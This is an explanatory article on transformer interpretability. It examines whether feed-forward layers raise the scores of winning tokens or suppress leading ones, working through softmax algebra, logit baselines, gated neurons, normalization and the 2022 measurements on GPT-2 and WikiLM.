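# Do transformer feed-forward layers promote tokens or eliminate them?

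## How a feed-forward layer changes a next-token prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Such a model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities in a stack of layers, each containing an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position by itself. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have asked what these layers do to the prediction. A feed-forward layer could make a token the top prediction by raising that token's score, which researchers call promotion, or by lowering the scores of the tokens ahead of it, which they call elimination.

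### From tokens to probabilities

Transformers operate on tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines as linguistic units that can be whole words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257, and the newer gpt-oss-120b has 201,088, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far. To write a longer text, it picks a token, appends it and predicts again.

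An embedding matrix first maps each input token to a vector, a list of numbers whose length $d$ stays the same throughout the network (2,880 in gpt-oss-120b). Each attention and feed-forward layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the sum of the original embedding and all layer outputs so far the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer's output stays in it unless a later layer adds the negative of that output.

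Attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. Given the text "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model predicts the next token at the last position, where the stream starts as the embedding of "in". Attention heads, the units of an attention layer, weight the earlier positions, gather information from them and add it to the stream at "in". The feed-forward layer then processes the resulting vector without using information from any other position.

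In a typical GPT-2-generation transformer, an attention layer has about $4d^2$ parameters and a feed-forward layer about $8d^2$, so the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of their combined parameters. The share is much higher in some newer models. By OpenAI's count, 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters in gpt-oss-120b are in its feed-forward layers. That model is a mixture of experts, in which each of the 36 layers contains 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and each token passes through only four of them.

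After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $E$ converts the stream into scores. It has one vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the dot product of $\mathbf{e}_w$ with the stream (multiply the matching entries, then add them up) is that token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

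where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A token's probability therefore depends on its rivals' logits as well as its own, which is why elimination is a possibility at all.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum of value vectors

A feed-forward layer consists of a large number of neurons, usually several times more than the stream has dimensions. Each neuron $i$ has two vectors of fixed weights, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$. When the stream $\mathbf{x}$ arrives, the neuron takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with its key and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $f$. The outcome is a single number, the coefficient $m_i$. The neuron multiplies its value vector by this number, and the layer's output is the sum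 over all the neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i} f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)\, \mathbf{v}_i = \sum_{i} m_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

The value vectors are the same for every input, so an input affects the layer's output only through the coefficients, which set how much of each value vector goes into the sum. Some models also add constant bias terms, but these do not affect the argument.

The names come from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that the formula is almost identical to that of a neural memory, an older kind of network that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the stored values. The only difference is that a neural memory normalizes its weights to sum to one.

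They also had evidence that the analogy extends beyond mathematical form. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys in one trained model, they retrieved the 25 training texts that produced the largest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. One key in the tenth layer responded to texts about being part of something, and one in the thirteenth responded to texts that end in a time range.

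Some value vectors give their highest score to the token that completes the pattern their key detects. One in the fifteenth layer scores "part" highest, and "part" was the actual next token in 92% of the 50 texts that activated its key most strongly, such as one ending in "owing in large". This example is hand-picked. In general, at most 3.5% of value vectors had a top token that matched the next token of the text that activated their key most strongly, and almost none did in the lower ten layers. Even so, 3.5% is thousands of times the rate expected from random guessing.

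*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls one neuron's share of the output, the product $m_i \mathbf{v}_i$, a sub-update. A layer with 4,096 neurons makes 4,096 sub-updates to the stream at each position, though only a few have large coefficients $m_i$.

The decomposition also holds for newer designs. Many current models, including gpt-oss-120b, use a gated activation function called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two values from the stream and multiplies them. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write such a layer as the same weighted sum in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The coefficient is computed differently, and in both gated models and GPT-2 it can be negative as well as positive.

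### Reading the stream and its updates as token scores

The unembedding is a linear map, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding up the results. If the stream is $\mathbf{x}$ before a feed-forward layer and $\mathbf{x} + \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$ after it, then

$$E\Big(\mathbf{x} + \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i\Big) = E\mathbf{x} + \sum_i m_i\, E\mathbf{v}_i$$

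Each term here is a list with one number per vocabulary token. The term $E\mathbf{x}$ contains the logits the model would produce if it stopped before this layer, and each $m_i E\mathbf{v}_i$ contains the amounts one sub-update adds to them. For a token $w$, this amount is $m_i(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$, called the sub-update's token score. Geva and colleagues (2022) split this score into a static part and a dynamic part. The static part, $\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, depends only on the weights and determines how the value vector ranks the vocabulary. The dynamic part, the coefficient $m_i$, depends on the input and multiplies every token's static score by the same amount. For example, if a value vector has static scores of 0.5 for "tea" and −0.2 for "car" and its coefficient is 3, the sub-update adds 1.5 to the logit of "tea" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit of "car".

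The tokens with the highest static scores for a value vector often share a recognizable theme. For one value vector in GPT-2, these tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

The same algebra applies to the whole network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final logits are a sum of contributions from the initial embedding, every attention head and every feed-forward layer. These contributions include only direct effects. A sub-update in the fifth layer also changes the input to every later layer, but its token scores leave out the resulting changes in those layers' outputs.

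The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method of reading an intermediate stream through the unembedding and named it the logit lens. In GPT-2, the top token at intermediate depths was often a sensible guess that later layers revised. After the words "model with 175", for example, the top intermediate token was "million", but the final prediction was a comma. The method is not guaranteed to work, because a network could encode its guesses differently at every depth. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not. Each layer adds to the stream, so it can easily leave most of the stream unchanged, and a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones.

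Normalization makes the readings approximate. Before the unembedding, most models rescale the residual stream to a standard size, using a factor that depends on the entire vector. The logits split into separate contributions only if one treats that factor as fixed. Geva and colleagues (2022) checked how much this matters for individual value vectors in GPT-2 by comparing the 30 highest-scoring tokens with and without normalization. The two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with roughly zero for random vectors. Normalization therefore probably preserves a value vector's general theme, but the exact ranking of tokens is not very reliable.

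Readings from early layers are less reliable still. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the encoding changes gradually with depth, so the unembedding can misread vectors from layers far below the final one. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens applies a small trained correction for each layer before the unembedding.

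Early guesses have little to do with the text, even in corrected readings. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). After the first layer, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early top tokens were no longer ranked first by the final layer. Feed-forward layers could contribute to these changes either by promoting new tokens or by eliminating the early ones.

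### The veto conjecture

The idea that feed-forward layers might work by elimination first appeared in the 2020 paper on key-value memories. Its experiments used a language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 value vectors, and the vocabulary has nearly 270,000 whole words. The activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the coefficients are never negative.

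Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 random text beginnings through the model. Typically, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active, producing hundreds of sub-updates or more. The researchers then compared the top token of the layer's summed output with the top token of each of the 4,096 value vectors. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the value vectors' top tokens in at least about 68% of the examples.

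A sum of value vectors can easily favor a token that none of them ranks first. If three value vectors have "coffee", "sugar" and "milk" as their top tokens and all three have "tea" as a close second, the sum will favor "tea". The test for composition is also strict, because a match with any single value vector counts against it, even if that vector contributed nothing to the output. The result means less in the lower layers, where the value vectors hardly predict anything when read as token scores, but it held in the upper layers too. The exceptions, where some value vector did share the layer's top token, were mostly easy cases. In 60% of them the target was a common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the text was shorter than five tokens.

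The next step was to compare, for each example, the top tokens of the stream before the layer, the layer's output alone, and their sum. If the first two are the same token, it must also be the top token of the sum, because it scores highest in both. If they differ, the sum's top token may be the stream's, the layer's, or a third token.

In the vast majority of examples, the residual stream's top token stayed the same after the feed-forward layer's update, and the layer's own top token was usually a different one. Surprisingly, when the stream's top token did change, it rarely changed to the layer's. It usually changed to a third token, which Geva and colleagues describe as a "compromise" between the two. They read 100 such cases from the last layer. In 34, the new token was related to the old one, as when "later" became "earlier" or "gastric" became "stomach". In the other 66, the new token's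 meaning was far from the old one's, as when "people" became "same".

To explain the compromises, the paper conjectures that the feed-forward layer may "veto" the leading candidate. The layer would push down the top token, without necessarily favoring the new leader, and probability would shift to one of the other strong candidates already in the stream. The paper does not test this conjecture.

The compromise result doesn't show whether the layer promotes or eliminates tokens, because either could produce it. Suppose the stream's leading token is "cow", "dog" is a close second, and "apple" is far behind. The made-up numbers below show three updates that a feed-forward layer could add to the logits.

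| Token | Logit before the layer | Elimination | Promotion | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 8.0 | −2, to 6.0 | 0, to 8.0 | −1, to 7.0 |
| dog | 7.5 | 0, to 7.5 | +2, to 9.5 | +1, to 8.5 |
| apple | 1.0 | +3, to 4.0 | +3, to 4.0 | +3, to 4.0 |

In all three columns, "dog" overtakes "cow" and ends with a score 1.5 higher. The layer's own top token is "apple" each time, but "apple" stays in third place because it started so far behind. The top tokens alone would show the same compromise in every column, so the scores are needed to tell the columns apart.

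### Three mechanisms and what they predict

Geva and colleagues (2022) named three ways in which sub-updates could make a token the top prediction: promotion, elimination and a mixture of both. Each implies something about both the token that moves into first place and the token it replaces.

If the layer works by promotion, sub-updates give the winner clearly positive scores. The loser's scores should be close to zero on balance, since its logit may not fall and it drops in the ranking only because another token has passed it.

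If the layer works by elimination, the token that loses first place should receive clearly negative scores, at least from the sub-updates that most influence the residual stream. The token that replaces it should receive scores near zero. It can take first place without support from the layer because earlier layers had already ranked it close behind.

If a feed-forward layer both promotes and eliminates tokens, the winner would get a positive score and the loser a negative one in the same update. The two effects could be equally strong, or one could account for most of the change, so a mixture could fall anywhere between pure promotion and pure elimination. To find out where real models fall in this range, the 2022 paper measured the scores of winning and losing tokens in GPT-2 and in the 16-layer model that had prompted the conjecture.

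## What it means mathematically to raise or lower a token

The definitions of promotion and elimination use the signs of token scores. But a token score is added to a logit, and softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a token can receive a positive score and still become less probable. The meaning of a sign also depends on the neuron's coefficient, which can be negative, and on the normalization before the unembedding.

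### How one sub-update changes a probability

Suppose the stream gives token $w$ the logit $z_w$ and the probability $p(w)$, and a sub-update then adds a score $s_w$ to the logit of every token $w$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the softmax numerator becomes $\exp(z_w)\exp(s_w)$. Dividing numerator and denominator by the old normalizer, $\sum_u \exp(z_u)$, turns the old logits into the old probabilities:

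$$p'(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w + s_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u + s_u)} = \frac{p(w)\exp(s_w)}{\sum_u p(u)\exp(s_u)}$$

The denominator on the right is an average of $\exp(s_u)$ over the vocabulary, in which each token counts in proportion to its old probability. The probability of $w$ rises only if $\exp(s_w)$ is above this average, which means

$$s_w > \log \sum_u p(u)\exp(s_u)$$

The right-hand side is a threshold that all tokens share, and it lies between the lowest score and the highest. Unless all the scores are equal, the token with the highest score therefore gains probability and the token with the lowest score loses it, whatever the signs of those scores. Tokens in between can gain or lose probability.

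In the following example, a sub-update gives positive scores to two of three tokens.

| Token | Probability before | Score | Probability × exp(score) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 0.50 | +1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| dog | 0.30 | +2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| cat | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The fourth column adds up to 3.78, whose logarithm is about 1.33. Only "dog" scores above that threshold. "Cow" has a score of +1 but still loses more than a quarter of its probability and falls from first place.

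Geva and colleagues stated a simpler rule in 2022, that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative score decreases it. They derived it by writing the new probability as proportional to $\exp(z_w)\exp(s_w)$ and treating the softmax normalizer as constant. The normalizer is the same for every token, so this works for comparing two tokens after the same update. But the update changes the normalizer, which grows by a factor of 3.78 in the example, so the sign of a token's score doesn't determine whether its probability rises or falls. Taken literally, the rule would let every token gain probability at once if all scores were positive, which is impossible because probabilities must add up to one.

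*Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of neurons across languages and tasks, repeats the derivation and also treats the normalizer as constant. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to it with an example of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. Adding a score of 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises only the first token's probability, from 3% to 20%, even though every score is positive. The last token's probability falls from 64% to 53%. A token with a negative score can also gain probability. If the scores are −6 for the first token and −2 for the rest, the last token rises from 64% to 67%.

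The simple rule works well when the threshold is near zero, as it is when the tokens that hold most of the probability receive scores near zero. It is also usually right for an unlikely token with a large positive score. It is least reliable for the leading candidates, because they hold most of the probability and so largely determine the threshold. These are also the tokens that matter when asking whether feed-forward layers promote or eliminate tokens.

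### Why the sign of a score depends on a baseline

Subtracting 2 from every score in the example changes them to −1 for "cow", 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat". Each entry in the fourth column is multiplied by $\exp(-2)$, which cancels in the division, so the three tokens' probabilities are still 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. But the update now looks like pure elimination, because "dog" has a score of 0 and comes out on top because the scores for the other two tokens are negative.

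Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, a property called shift invariance. In the earlier table of made-up updates to "cow", "dog" and "apple", the elimination and promotion columns were different updates only because "apple" received +3 in both. If "apple" had received +1 in the elimination column, the two columns would have differed by the same amount for every token, and the softmax would have given the same probabilities for both.

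A shift of this kind can be built into a model's weights. Adding the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every token's unembedding vector, while leaving the input embeddings unchanged, changes every logit by $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters the unembedding. This amount is the same for all tokens, so the model's predictions stay the same on every text. However, the static scores of a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ all change by $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, and with a suitable $\mathbf{c}$ they could all become positive or all negative. The token vectors of trained transformers often share an offset from the origin, so raw scores can contain a sizeable amount that is common to the whole vocabulary and has no effect on the prediction.

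Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this freedom to fool an explanation method for image classifiers. They modified VGG19, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, by adding the same quantity to every class score, namely ten times the summed activations in the upper left corner of the network's last pooling layer. This did not change the output probabilities. Heatmaps meant to show which part of an image mattered also stayed the same when computed from those probabilities, but when computed from the scores before the softmax, they highlighted the upper left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. *Beyond Softmax* (2025), also about image classifiers, calls the underlying problem "sign collapse". The softmax depends on relative differences among logits and not on their absolute sign, so scores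 derived from it can fail to distinguish evidence for a class from inhibition.

Training on the prediction loss does not set a baseline either. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the gradient of that loss with respect to a token's logit as the predicted probability minus the target probability. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the gradient adds up to zero over the vocabulary and never pushes all logits in the same direction. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the loss stays the same when all logits shift by the same amount. A penalty on large weights may still favor one baseline over another, but that preference is unrelated to the model's predictions.

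Adding the same amount to every logit does, however, change the probabilities in models that apply a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) discusses soft-capping, which replaces each logit $z$ with $s\tanh(z/s)$ to keep it between $-s$ and $s$. With a cap of 30, logits of 10 and 20 become about 9.6 and 17.5, a gap of 7.8. If both are first raised by 10, they become about 17.5 and 22.8, and the gap shrinks to 5.4. The raw scores of such a model are therefore less arbitrary.

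Differences between the scores of two tokens do not depend on the baseline. For any tokens $a$ and $b$, the normalizer cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p'(a)}{p'(b)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + (s_a - s_b)$$

In both versions of the example, the score of "dog" rises by 1 relative to that of "cow". This multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cow" by $e$, or about 2.72, from 0.6 to 1.63. "Dog" becomes the more likely of the two because 1 is larger than its initial deficit, $\log(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.51$.

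However, the difference between two tokens' logits does not show whether one was promoted or the other eliminated. Raising the logit of "dog" by 1 changes the odds between "dog" and "cow" exactly as much as lowering the logit of "cow" by 1. The two updates differ only in how they change the odds against other tokens. Raising "dog" makes it more likely relative to "cat", while lowering "cow" makes "cat" more likely relative to "cow". Calling an update promotion or elimination therefore requires choosing reference tokens.

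### Common baselines

Whether an update raises or lowers a token depends on the reference, and researchers have used several. The table compares four of them using the original scores of +1, +2 and 0.

| Measure | What it subtracts from the score | cow | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | nothing | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Mean-centered score | the average score over the vocabulary | 0 | +1 | −1 |
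| Change in log probability | the threshold, 1.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| Change in margin | the change in the strongest rival's logit | −1 | +1 | −1.49 |

The margin is a token's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival. For "cat", the strongest rival is "cow" before the update and "dog" after it. The update raises "dog" on every measure, but it raises "cow" on the raw score, leaves it unchanged on the centered score and lowers it on the other two.

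Raw scores are the simplest choice, and the 2022 measurements of winning and losing tokens use them. They can be summed over sub-updates, but they include any offset that the whole vocabulary shares.

Centering removes that offset. If we subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's unembedding vector once, every value vector's scores will average to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) centers the logits of a 7-billion-parameter model before measuring how much each layer contributes to the top token. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks how a model's predictions change during reasoning, also removes the mean from logits before comparing them. Centered scores still add up over sub-updates, and adding the same amount to every token's raw score doesn't change them.

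Centering can mislead because it counts every token equally, while a typical prediction has only a few plausible candidates in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Suppose a sub-update gives 0 to "cow", "dog" and "cat", which together hold nearly all the probability, and −1 to the 50,000 other tokens. The average score is then almost −1, so the three animals have centered scores of about +1. Yet their probabilities barely change, because the tokens that the update pushed down had almost no probability to lose. A centered score measures promotion relative to an average token, which may not have been a plausible candidate.

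The change in log probability weights tokens by how likely they are. It equals $s_w$ minus the threshold, so it is positive when the token's probability rises and negative when it falls. However, it depends on everything else in the stream. The same sub-update can raise a token's probability when one set of competing tokens is likely and lower it when another set is. When there are several sub-updates, the effect of each also depends on the order in which they are added.

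Yu and Ananiadou tested this measure for finding important neurons. They gave GPT2-large 1,350 factual prompts and Llama-7B 3,141, and used each of eight measures to pick ten feed-forward neurons per prompt. They then set those neurons' parameters to zero and reran the model. Zeroing the neurons chosen by the increase in log probability had the largest effect, lowering the average probability of the correct token from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. When they chose neurons by reading each sub-update on its own, without the stream it adds to, the probabilities fell to 3.6% and 10.8%. Including the stream therefore improves the selection, but an analysis that ignores it still finds many of the important neurons.

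Selecting neurons by the increase in a token's probability worked slightly worse than selecting them by the increase in its log probability. In Llama-7B, the first method found neurons only from layer 23 upward, while the second also found some as early as layer 17. This is probably because the same increase in a token's score raises a tiny probability by only a tiny absolute amount, so early contributions to a still unlikely token look negligible.

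The margin measures whether a token is winning and by how much. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses it to measure the damage from removing parts of a model, since the margin reaches zero exactly when the prediction flips. A change in the margin doesn't show whether the token's score or its competitor's moved, so it can't distinguish promotion from elimination.

### When the coefficient is negative

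Unlike the choice of baseline, which affects how one reads a list of scores, the sign of a neuron's coefficient changes the scores themselves. With a coefficient of −3 instead of 3, the value vector from the earlier example subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "tea" and adds 0.6 to that of "car". The tokens at the top of its ranking are now the ones it lowers most, and the ones it raises most are at the bottom, where a list of top tokens would not show them.

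A negative coefficient reverses the difference between any two tokens' scores, and no change of baseline can undo that. A token can still lose probability under both the original update and the reversed one. In the first example, the scores were +1 for "cow", +2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Reversing them raises "cat" from 0.20 to 0.47 and lowers "dog" from 0.30 to 0.10. "Cow" falls both times, this time from 0.50 to 0.43, because the original update shifts probability to "dog" and the reversed one shifts it to "cat".

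How negative a coefficient can get depends on the activation function.

| Activation | Coefficient | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | the input, or zero if the input is negative | none |
| GELU | the input times the standard normal probability of a value below it | small, never below about −0.17 |
| SwiGLU | Swish of one reading of the stream times a second reading | no lower limit |

With ReLU, which the 16-layer WikiText model uses, a value vector's static scores always have the same signs as its token scores. GPT-2 uses GELU, whose output is slightly negative for negative inputs and lowest near an input of −0.75. Although these negative coefficients are small, Geva and colleagues observed that some of the ten most dominant sub-updates in a GPT-2 layer had them. They suggest that GELU may succeed partly because negative coefficients let a model reverse a value vector's scores.

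Each neuron in a SwiGLU model takes the dot product of the stream with a gate vector and with a linear input vector. It applies the function Swish (similar in shape to GELU) to the gate reading, then multiplies the result by the linear reading to get the coefficient on its value vector. The linear reading can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a strongly positive gate reading and a strongly negative linear reading produce a strongly negative coefficient, so the same neuron can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. GeGLU, which uses GELU in place of Swish, behaves the same way.

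One of their examples is a neuron in OLMo-7B whose value vector points away from the token "when". The gate reading is positive if the stream does not already favor "when", and the linear reading is negative if the stream favors other words about time. If both are true, the coefficient is negative, and subtracting a vector that points away from "when" raises "when". If the stream favors neither "when" nor other time words, the coefficient is positive and the neuron lowers "when" further.

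Small negative values of Swish can also matter. Another OLMo-7B neuron has a value vector that points away from "again". After words like "once", where "again" is plausible, its gate reading is slightly negative and its linear reading is positive. This makes the coefficient slightly negative, which raises "again". Gerstner and Schütze chose both neurons because they expected them to be easy to interpret, so the examples don't show how often neurons behave this way.

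The sign of a gated neuron's value vector is a matter of convention. Flipping the signs of both the linear input vector and the value vector also flips the sign of the coefficient, so the neuron's output stays the same, but its top tokens become its bottom tokens. ReLU and GELU neurons lack this symmetry because flipping their input weights changes which inputs activate them.

Oskin measured what share of the components that carry a prediction have negative coefficients. The share was 0% in GPT-2 and 4% in a similar GELU model that Oskin trained, but 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, which have gated feed-forward layers. The GPT-2 result is consistent with the negative sub-updates that Geva and colleagues saw in that model, because a sub-update can be among the largest in its layer without contributing to the predicted token.

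Oskin then tested predictions that ignore the coefficient's sign by amplifying a component and checking whether the top tokens of its value vector rose more than those of another component. For components with negative coefficients, they did so 4% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 11% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over all components, the rates were 52% and 57%, little better than chance. Taking the sign into account raised these overall rates to 96% and 97%. In gated models, then, a value vector's top tokens are not evidence of promotion unless one also knows the sign of the coefficient on the input in question.

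### How the final normalization changes token scores

RMSNorm, a common form of the normalization before the unembedding, measures the stream's size by the square root of its mean squared entry and divides by it. Let $\rho$ be that size for the stream $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\gamma$ be a list of learned factors that rescale each dimension. The logit of a token is then $z_w = \mathbf{e}_w \cdot (\gamma \odot \mathbf{x}) / \rho$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If the last feed-forward layer adds a sub-update $m_i \mathbf{v}_i$ and the size of the stream becomes $\rho'$, the new logit is

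$$z'_w = \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\, z_w + \frac{m_i\, \mathbf{e}_w \cdot (\gamma \odot \mathbf{v}_i)}{\rho'}$$

The second term is the sub-update's token score, rescaled. The first term means that the sub-update also multiplies every existing logit by the same factor. If the stream gets larger, all gaps between logits shrink and the probabilities become more even. If it gets smaller, the gaps widen and the model becomes more confident. (Some neurons, called entropy neurons, act mainly through this route.)

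Token scores can therefore be large even when the sub-update has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a sub-update points in the same direction as the stream and is a tenth as long. Each token's score is then 10% of its logit. But the stream also grows by 10%, so dividing by its size removes the whole change.

McGrath and colleagues hold the size of the stream fixed at its value when the model processed the text, so that the scores add up. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of attention heads, starts from a linear approximation that includes the change in size, but its final score leaves out the normalization. With $\rho$ fixed, normalization divides all scores at a position by the same positive number, so it cannot change their signs or order. The factors in $\gamma$ can change both, because they scale some dimensions of a value vector more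 than others.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean entry of the vector and can add a learned offset. Geva and colleagues compared a value vector's top 30 tokens with and without LayerNorm and found a 64.5% overlap. This is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists, so about 23 or 24 of the 30 tokens were shared. However, they applied LayerNorm to each value vector by itself, while the model applies it to the whole stream. Their test therefore does not measure how much a sub-update changes the size of the stream, or how that change affects the logits.

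That effect can be large when one removes parts of a model, because the stream becomes smaller. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which increases the magnitude of every logit. Suppose the top two logits are −78 and −80 and both grow in magnitude by 10%, to −85.8 and −88. The leading token's logit has fallen by 7.8, which looks like heavy damage, but its margin over the second token has increased from 2 to 2.2.

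GPT-2's logits really are in this range: in Oskin's measurements, the typical logit of the predicted token was −77.8. At the median number of removed components, the raw logit and the margin disagreed in 39% of cases about whether a removal had helped or hurt the token. The figure was 30% in OLMo-2 1B, 5% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3% in the GELU model that Oskin trained. When Oskin instead adds up the contributions to a prediction without removing anything, the formula holds the size of the stream fixed, includes the factors in $\gamma$, uses the coefficient with its sign and subtracts the average unembedding vector $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$:

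$$\text{contribution of neuron } i \text{ to token } w = m_i\, \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (\mathbf{e}_w - \bar{\mathbf{e}})}{\rho}$$

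## The 2022 measurement of scores for winning and losing tokens

In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested whether feed-forward layers promote or eliminate tokens by finding the updates at which a token takes or loses first place and examining the scores those updates give it. They concluded that the layers mainly promote tokens. The evidence is fairly good in GPT-2 but much weaker in the other model they tested, which had prompted the veto conjecture.

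### Saturation and elimination events

The researchers tested the 16-layer model from the 2020 study, which the 2022 paper calls WikiLM, and a 24-layer GPT-2. Both models have 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The researchers ran them on 2,000 random examples from the WikiText-103 validation set, which neither model had seen in training.

The 2022 study applied the unembedding to the residual stream before and after each feed-forward update to find two kinds of event. A saturation event is an update that moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it stays through the last layer. An elimination event is the update that, for a given input, drops the leading token furthest down the ranking.

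The paper illustrates both events with an update that changes the ranking from "cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear" to "dog, cat, goat, horse, cow, bear". "Dog" rises from third place to first, which is a saturation event if it then stays on top through the last layer. "Cow" falls from first place to fifth, which is an elimination event if no other layer drops its own leading token further.

The researchers found 1,184 saturation events in WikiLM and 1,579 in GPT-2. Each example can have at most one. Some have none because an attention layer can also put the final token in first place, and because the researchers left out the last layer. They found 1,909 elimination events in WikiLM and 1,996 in GPT-2, nearly one per example.

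For each event, Geva and colleagues computed the scores of the token that rose or fell, using the ten dominant sub-updates of the layer's 4,096. The dominant sub-updates are those with the largest $|m_i|\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert$, the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. This product measures how far a sub-update moves the stream, regardless of which tokens it promotes or eliminates, so selecting by it does not favor either effect. For comparison, they also used ten random sub-updates from the same layer. They recorded the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores in each event and averaged each of these over all events.

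| Model and sub-updates | Event | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, dominant | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, dominant | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| GPT-2, random | saturation | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2, random | elimination | 0.1 | < 0.01 | −0.1 |
| WikiLM, dominant | saturation | 1.2 | < 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, dominant | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
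| WikiLM, random | saturation | 0.02 | < 0.01 | −0.02 |
| WikiLM, random | elimination | 0.02 | < 0.01 | −0.02 |

The GPT-2 scores leave out the final normalization, so they are not in units of actual logits. They can be compared with each other but not with the WikiLM scores.

### Why the losers appear to be overtaken

The argument for promotion is easiest to follow in GPT-2. A winning token receives a mean score of 1.3 from each of ten sub-updates, or 13 in total. Its highest score from a sub-update (8.5) is also much larger in magnitude than its lowest (−4.9). The layer therefore raises the winning token's score, and a few strong sub-updates account for much of the increase.

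A losing token receives a mean score of 0.1, for a slightly positive total of 1. Its strongest positive and negative scores, 4.0 and −3.6, nearly cancel. The total should be clearly negative if the layer removed leading tokens by pushing them down. The token still falls in the ranking, which can only happen if other tokens rise past it, since its own score barely changes. Geva and colleagues infer that losing tokens "are not being eliminated directly".

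The minimum scores support this too. In both models, they are more negative for winners than for losers (−4.9 against −3.6 in GPT-2, and −0.8 against −0.5 in WikiLM). If the layers worked by eliminating tokens, the losers should have the more negative scores.

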